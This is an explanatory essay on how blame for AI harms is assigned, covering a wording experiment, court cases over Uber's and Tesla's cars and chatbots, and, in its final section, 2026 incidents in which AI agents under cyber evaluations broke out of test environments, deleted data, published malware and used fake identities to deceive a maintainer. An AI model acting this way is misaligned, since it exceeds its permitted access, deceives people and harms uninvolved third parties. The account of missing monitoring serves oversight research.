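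The researchers prepared two versions of each text. The human-like version used verbs normally used for people, or made the AI the one that acts. For example, one passage says that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including an account of an AI system that threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

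Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) in six short stories. In one of them, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The stories before and after the reading were different, so a small change within one group may only reflect the new stories. The effect of wording is the difference between the changes in two groups. The table gives average ranks before and after reading for three of the five groups.

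| Text | Participants | User | Developer or deployer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 1.77 → 1.72 | 2.06 → 2.09 | 2.17 → 2.19 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 1.85 → 1.75 | 1.97 → 2.01 | 2.18 → 2.25 |
| Catastrophic risks | 97 | 1.80 → 1.82 | 1.96 → 2.01 | 2.24 → 2.17 |

The developer's average rank rose by 0.03 with human-like wording and 0.04 with plain wording, so there is no sign that human-like wording led readers to excuse developers. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. When they combined the texts on language models and recommendation systems, the data were 6.4 times as probable if wording had no effect on the developer's rank as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The factor was 6.7 for the user's rank and 7.3 for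 the AI's. By convention, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence.

The articles about catastrophe lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32, while both rose slightly in the other four groups. But the responsibility ranking hardly changed. The evidence moderately favoured no change for the user and the developer, and was inconclusive for the AI. After reading about a system that used blackmail, people on average still ranked the AI least responsible of the three.

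Hou and colleagues included the articles about catastrophe to check that one reading session could change people's views at all. Those articles did change some views, but not views on responsibility, so the experiment does not show that its ranking questions would have detected a real change in blame. People may have stable views about who should answer for AI, or the stories may have left little room for disagreement. In several of the stories, a user fails to check what the AI has written, and most readers would blame the user whatever they had read beforehand.

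A ranking also does not show how much people blame each party. If the phrase "the AI decided" made readers think that nobody was much at fault for a collision, they might still rank the taxi firm first, and the ranking would stay the same even though they blamed the firm less. The combined option "developer or deployer" would also hide any shift of blame between the two.

Critics of human-like language can reply that nobody forms a view of AI in one sitting, and that a small effect of wording people read every day could build up over years. Hou and colleagues accept this possibility and did not test repeated exposure. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no evidence that the effect exists. Hou and colleagues did look for one way the effect might spread, by asking participants, before and after reading, to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Participants who read the human-like texts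 did not clearly use more human-like language than those who read the plain ones. The articles about catastrophe seemed to increase such language. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, although the printed Bayes factor of 2.67 is in the range they treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

### Changing who appears to act

The participants read general articles about AI and then judged unrelated stories, so the experiment did not test the wording of a report about a particular harm. A direct test would give two groups the same report, except that one group would read that "the taxi" failed to stop for the pedestrian and the other that "the taxi firm" did. Researchers would have to tell both groups that the firm ran the taxi, because otherwise any difference between them could come from that extra information instead of the wording.

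Some of the edits by Hou and colleagues came close to changing the named decision maker. In the human-like text, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy and watch, while in the plain text, companies use the systems to do so. For participants who read about recommendation systems, the evidence moderately favoured no effect of the wording on the ranks of the developer and the AI, and was inconclusive for the user's rank.

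Other evidence suggests that people can see an AI as an agent without excusing its developer. When Lima and colleagues asked participants to explain how much they blamed an AI, those who emphasised that it could act by itself blamed its developer more than others did. Those who said that it makes no sense to blame a machine tended to blame the developer less. Critics of the phrase "the AI decided" would expect the opposite. The result agrees with the bank story, in which people blamed a careless developer heavily although the AI had chosen the crime. But people who are generally quick to blame may blame both the machine and its developer, which could also explain the result.

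*COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK in the Early Phase* (2020) used news-like stories about AI-generated vaccines. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its programmer, and blamed it marginally less than its human counterpart. Overall, they assigned less punishment than responsibility, and thought the government deserved more punishment than any party except the company that had developed the AI.

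## Court cases over cars and chatbots

A court that hears a case about an AI accident has to decide who is legally responsible, and its decision can cost a company millions or give a driver a criminal record. Four disputes from 2018 to 2026 concern a self-driving test car, a driver-assistance system, an airline's chatbot, and chatbots that teenagers had used before they died by suicide. In each, people disagreed about whether to blame someone close to the harm or a company that had made its decisions earlier.

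### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. An Uber operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was a bystander who had no say in whether Uber tested its cars there.

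The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle, and later for an unknown object and a cyclist |
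| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer left |

The software did not brake hard even in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead. According to investigators' documents that Fortune (2019) described, Uber had also not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

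The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars, and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. It could check videos of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors. The city had contributed too, because the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, beside signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

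The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars anyone from using its reports in a civil suit for damages. Still, it ranks the causes in its wording, putting the act closest to the collision first and the company's decisions second.

Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a different prosecutor's office had still not decided in November whether to charge the operator. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

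### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Two of her examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, attention to the operators' mistakes obscured problems in the design of the systems.

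The metaphor describes the criminal case in Tempe well. Uber designed the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and left one operator alone with a dull task, but only the operator faced prosecution. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could therefore have expected some operator to look away eventually. A colleague in the next seat might have told her to put the phone down.

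It is harder to argue that the operator had little control. Watching the road was her main duty, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow the car. The Tempe crash therefore differs from the experiments in which people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Her lawyers, however, said that the show was playing on one phone while she looked at Uber's staff messages on another. If they were right, her employer's own messages distracted her, and Elish's description would fit better.

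Uber also suffered consequences. It paid the family, stopped testing for months and later sold its self-driving division. The moral crumple zone protected it only from criminal punishment. In this case, the criminal process seems to have left out a second party at fault rather than blamed an innocent one.

The difference in how the operator and Uber were treated may be due more to criminal law than to public opinion. Prosecutors could rely on a video of the operator looking away from the road, but to convict Uber they would have had to show that decisions by many engineers and managers amounted to a crime. This resembles the difficulty Beck described, although Uber was a single company and its decisions were fairly easy to trace.

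### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and he had bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

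Angulo and Benavides were bystanders. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee, the driver, and took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, where it was less safe. Their lead lawyer also told the jury that choosing the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla replied that the driver had caused the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road.

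In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's part of the damages. The figures in the whole-loss column are calculated from Tesla's 33% share.

| Award | Whole loss | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
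| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | $242.6 million |

Under Florida's rules, Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of the compensation, about $86 million. If the jury had divided the fault equally, Tesla would have owed $64.5 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. But punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish a defendant and deter others, made up 82% of what Tesla owed. The jury in this civil case imposed punitive damages only on Tesla, although it thought the driver twice as much at fault, whereas in Tempe the operator received all the criminal punishment.

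Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the verdict. Tesla later asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it, partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The plaintiffs could present Musk's claims and the name "Autopilot" as part of what Tesla had done wrong, because drivers had encountered these words before the crash, and a driver who believes that a car can drive itself may watch the road less. Wording can therefore matter in court without being the kind of framing that Hou and colleagues tested.

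In July 2026, while Tesla's appeal was pending, several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the appeals court not to expand product liability into a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The worry is reasonable, since a jury can always imagine one more safety feature after a crash. But if industry practice settled the matter, no carmaker would be liable for a danger that all carmakers had ignored. American courts have long treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

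The punitive award is also in dispute. WLF's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) sets out the argument that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court used only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would be about $128 million, and the jury's division of fault would limit the punitive damages as well as the compensation.

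### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought two flights and applied six days after the first purchase. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company would update it.

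Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that Air Canada was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The description of the chatbot as a separate entity was Rivers's, although many people have since cited the case as one in which an airline said that its chatbot was responsible for itself.

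Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and should not have to check one against the other. He found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In Luhmann's terms, Air Canada tried to attribute the loss to the customer's decision to rely on the chatbot, but the tribunal attributed it to the company.

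Rivers ordered the company to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (Two slips of $10 in his arithmetic made the damages $20 too low.)

The decision has little authority over other courts. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The company mentioned a contractual defence but never supplied the contract. It also did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers did not have to consider whether anyone could have predicted the answer, and Matthias's argument about machines that learn was never tested. But the tribunal did not need to find the employee or supplier who had made the mistake. Giving the information to a customer was enough to make the airline answerable for careless inaccuracy.

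### The suits over teenagers' deaths

Parents who have sued AI companies over a child's suicide will find it harder to show what caused the harm than Moffatt did. Suicide usually has several causes, and the chatbot's user is also the person who died. The families say that companies designed chatbots to keep vulnerable young people talking. The companies cite misuse or earlier illness, or deny that they had any legal duty.

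#### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Both founders had worked at Google before and after starting the company. Garcia argued that the app had made her son emotionally dependent on a chatbot and lacked proper safeguards for children.

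Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. Garcia still had to prove that the design was defective and had caused the death.

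She never had to, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled five cases, including Garcia's. The court filings announcing the agreement did not give its terms, and a settlement is not an admission of fault.

Character.AI changed its product without waiting for a verdict, adding messages that direct users to mental health resources and stopping users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but US senators were also investigating the company's safety practices, so the effects are hard to separate.

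#### OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether the company had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI had released that version, GPT-4o, eleven months before Adam's death.

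The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argue that OpenAI could stop conversations automatically, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm. Luhmann's theory allows an omission to be treated as a decision, and the existing copyright safeguard makes it easier to treat this one that way.

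OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

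The 100 messages could help either side. A jury might conclude that OpenAI did what it could, or that a system that had detected the danger so many times should have ended the conversation. Evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts could also help either side. It suggests that ChatGPT was not the only cause, but in many legal systems a defendant can be liable for worsening an existing danger.

The number of suits has grown quickly. In February 2026 a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Some of these involve adults and harms other than suicide. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). At the start of December there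 were 33 (San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His father said the family had thought ChatGPT was safe, and that Mathias would not have used it if he had known of a risk. Paaßen and colleagues hold that a person takes a risk only if they know about the possible harm. By that definition, Mathias faced a danger rather than taking a risk, even though he chose to use the chatbot.

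At the start of December the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI would escape strict product liability if it is a service, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. If it is a product, a California jury could find its design defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its dangers outweighed its benefits. To apply the second test, jurors would have to compare OpenAI's design with a safer alternative, such as a version that ended conversations about self-harm. Conway's ruling on Character.AI may help the families, but it does not bind a California court.

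Other suits against OpenAI involve people who had not used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed separate lawsuits over the two deaths to continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's treatment of delusions caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. OpenAI cannot argue that Adams misused the chatbot, as it can with Soelberg.

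#### Payment after a bankruptcy

A family that wins or settles its case may still not receive the full amount. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself with court supervision. The company was once valued at $1 billion. Egypt Independent reports assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

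Character.AI attributed its troubles mainly to high costs, but its court papers also mention "potential litigation related liabilities", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reported. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, though that phrase doesn't show how much.

A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with rights over particular assets usually get paid first from those assets, while people with injury claims normally share what remains with other ordinary creditors. If $40 million remained to cover $100 million in valid claims from these creditors, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $2 million. When Character.AI filed, Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property, as the opening bid in an auction. A higher bid could leave more for the creditors, but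 the buyer need not take on the old claims.

Insurance or a second defendant can make up some of the difference. Garcia's decision to sue Google mattered partly for this reason, and partly because of the argument about who had built the technology. A family that sued only Character.AI might win every argument about its design decisions and still recover a smaller share of its loss than Moffatt did.

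### Defences that point to the user

In the Austrian news coverage that Brantner and Saurwein studied, industry speakers seldom held individual users responsible. In court, companies have a much stronger incentive to do so. Tesla blamed McGee's inattention, Air Canada said that Moffatt should have read another page, and OpenAI accused Adam Raine of misuse.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that companies prepare for this by telling users to be careful, as Character.AI does when it reminds them that its chatbots are not real people. They think such warnings shift responsibility away from the design, and that if an app is misleading enough to need the warning, teenagers should not have easy access to it. Their argument seems too general, since some useful products are dangerous only to people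 who ignore a clear instruction. But a warning is a weak defence if the company has good reason to expect that many users will ignore it, or if the design works against it, as it can when a chatbot imitates affection for hours.

Some defendants argue that the user was the only cause, which would clear the company of liability. Others ask the court to reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. The Key Largo jury rejected Tesla's argument that McGee alone was to blame but still assigned him most of the fault. Misuse usually helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a chatbot company can hardly claim that it could not foresee an unhappy teenager confiding in its product, even if its terms of service forbid some of those conversations.

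Who is suing also matters. McGee's carelessness could reduce Tesla's share of the compensation, but nobody could hold it against Benavides, who had made no decision about the car. In the teenagers' cases, the company says the teenager who died had misused the chatbot. A finding of misuse could reduce or defeat the family's claim, much as the victim's share of the fault did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with mock jurors.

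None of these companies based its case on the claim that its AI had acted by itself. Air Canada came closest, and the tribunal dismissed the idea in a few sentences. Some legislatures have since barred this defence, but the four disputes suggest that companies gain more from blaming a person than from blaming their own software.

### When an earlier design choice counted

Killoran and Park (2026) write in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that courts ask which people made which decisions and what obligations they had, not whether the AI is responsible. That is broadly true of these disputes, but each court could consider only the decisions that its type of case allowed. The next table shows the differences.

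| Case | Company's earlier decision | Question in the case | Did the earlier decision count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, criminal case | Removing the second operator the previous autumn | Did the operator commit a crime? | Not as a charge against Uber |
| Key Largo | Choosing Autopilot's name and where it could run, years before the crash | Was the car defective, and how should the fault be divided? | Yes, for 33% of the fault and all the punitive damages |
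| Air Canada | Putting a chatbot on its website | Did the company take reasonable care to be accurate? | Yes, for the whole loss |
| Raine | Releasing GPT-4o eleven months before the death | Is ChatGPT a product, and did its design or OpenAI's carelessness cause the death? | Not decided by December 2026 |

The age of the decision seems to have mattered little. Tesla's choices were the oldest and cost it the most, while Uber's were only months old and led to no charges against the company. The kind of claim mattered more. A company's earlier choices are the subject of a trial over defective design but only background when a driver is prosecuted. Because Uber itself was not charged, its lawyers never had to defend the removal of the second operator before a criminal jury.

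A company's earlier choice also carried more weight when the company should have anticipated the user's later mistake. Drivers drop their phones, and customers believe what they read on an airline's website. If a company can expect such behaviour, the user's mistake is no longer a complete defence, because a careful designer would have prepared for it. The NTSB used the same reasoning when it criticised Uber for doing too little about complacent operators. Its report could influence safety rules but could not make Uber liable.

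In these disputes, legal rules came first and determined whose decisions a judge or jury could consider, which complicates the claim that attributions change the law. A jury's verdict is itself an attribution, so the Tesla verdict cannot show that jurors' earlier opinions about carmakers changed the result. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar trials before jurors with different opinions.

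### Why most disputes never become precedents

A few well-known cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens, because cases that reach a verdict aren't typical. Benavides, for instance, shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible for a distracted driver's crash.

The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that trials tend to involve disputes in which the two sides expect different results, because when both can predict the result, they save money by settling. If Tesla's lawyers had thought they would probably lose $243 million, they would have had good reason to accept the offer to settle for $60 million, which would have prevented a verdict. Companies may also settle to avoid a precedent or to keep internal documents out of a public trial, as some critics suspect AI companies of doing.

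Many more people never complain. Moffatt pursued a claim worth less than a thousand dollars because the tribunal was cheap and did not require a lawyer. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit over software that the insurer UnitedHealth used in decisions about care for elderly patients. The plaintiffs allege that 90% of its denials were wrong and that the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions. If fewer than 1% did appeal, a study of only those patients would miss more than 99% of the people affected.

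Verdicts on similar products also differ. Electrek reports dozens of other Autopilot cases in the courts. In 2023, before Benavides, two Californian juries found for Tesla. The people suing in those cases included drivers or passengers of the cars, while Benavides and Angulo had been standing at the roadside. Luhmann's distinction suggests there would be more sympathy for the bystanders. But the crashes, evidence and state laws also differed, so three verdicts cannot show whether being a bystander affected the outcome.

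## AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

In the four disputes over cars and chatbots, companies mostly blamed a driver or a user. In 2026, AI developers had to explain attacks that no user had ordered. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks without human help, had attacked outside organisations or people during tests. The targets had not consented, so for them the attacks were a danger in Luhmann's sense. It was less clear whose decision the danger came from, and some of the institutions changed their accounts within weeks.

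### The incidents

All the attacks happened during tests of how well AI models can break into computers. In a typical test, the agent receives a practice network and has to find a hidden piece of data in it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, to learn what a model could do without them.

In mid-July Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused the breach during a test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

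Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth, from January, on 9 September. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its Claude models they had no internet access, but an error in a test environment built by a partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

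The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident on 28 July and disclosed it a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| Who ran the test | How the agents reached outsiders | Main targets |
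|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They found a way out of the test environment | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A configuration error left the internet open | Several outside organisations, in four incidents |
| AISI | AISI gave them internet access on purpose | A software project and its maintainer |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained that people had lumped these cases together although different things had gone wrong. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended AISI's test as "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start.

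### The test conditions and the model

AISI named several of its own choices as causes. It had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Mistakes in some instructions also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In Luhmann's terms, AISI attributed the harm that might have followed partly to its own decision.

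But the models behaved differently under the same conditions. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, concentrated in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other models also had open internet access and no filters but attacked outsiders less often, which suggests that these conditions do not fully explain the attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because a less capable model might be just as willing to attack but give up earlier, and the faulty instructions may have affected some models more than others. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 received these instructions in ten runs and tried a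 forbidden route in seven. AISI did not think the faulty instructions fully explained the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went beyond its task despite correct instructions.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were invented characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for this, the attack would look more like an understandable mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet.

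After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run when it was left to carry on with the task without being asked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They called this "motivated reasoning" because the model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often invalid, and it never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that the maintainer was real.

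The test conditions alone probably do not explain the attack, but the fault is not unique to Mythos 5 or Anthropic. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the wording of the question, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in the real world.

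Newer models attacked less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, in which case a developer can point to the improvement as a partial remedy. But AISI cannot rule out that the newer models are more cautious because they more often recognise a test. If that is the only reason, third parties are no safer than before.

### How the labs' explanations changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the Hugging Face breach, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." Fatimah (2026) quoted him under a headline blaming the model, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In the quoted sentence, Altman acknowledges that the models were OpenAI's, but he mentions neither a decision by the company nor an act by the model.

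OpenAI's later technical report was more specific. The company planned to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning and speed up its work on alignment, meaning training models to act as people intend. These remedies imply failures by both the company and the model. OpenAI also stated that safeguards it already used in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe. When a company has a protection and does not use it, as with the copyright safeguard in the Raine case, the omission looks more like a decision. OpenAI can reply that testing a model's full abilities requires turning some safeguards off. That is a good reason to turn off filters that make a model refuse, but a weaker reason to go without monitoring that could raise an alarm.

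Anthropic changed its account more openly. On 30 July it described its incidents as "closer to operational failures" and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. It instead attributed the attacks to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

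Anthropic's account of the British test changed in the same way. On 4 August, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By late October it was calling the model's own behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), which summed up that behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic still included the test conditions in its account, noting in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and run the model without the safeguards of Anthropic's general releases.

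Changing its explanation from "operational failure" to misalignment did little to shield Anthropic from blame. "Operational failure" pointed mainly to an environment that a partner had built, while misalignment points to how Anthropic trained its model. Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, which can be true even if misalignment was also a cause.

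Anthropic then searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. This is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. However, Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems in earlier models. Like the owner of an aggressive dog, it knew about the tendency even if it could not predict the target. Its checks before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

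The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described AISI, rather than the model, as the attacker, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier applied the term "genie behavior" to the British test. The comparison allows for blaming both the model and the people who gave it the task, because in stories the owner makes a wish and the genie carries it out in a way the owner never intended.

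### What the targets wanted

Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not plan to sue OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, he asked for "radical transparency", including complete records of what the models had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power. He treated OpenAI as owing something, regardless of what the models had done by themselves.

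The public has heard little from less prominent targets. AISI notified the GitHub users with whom the agents had interacted, and removed identifying details from the excerpts it published. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four incidents. Anonymity protects people who never asked for attention, but it also means the public knows the maintainer's side almost entirely from the institutions that tested or built the model. AISI's finding of no real-world harm does not cover how the maintainer felt about being the target of a deception, or whether the maintainer blamed AISI, Anthropic or the software.

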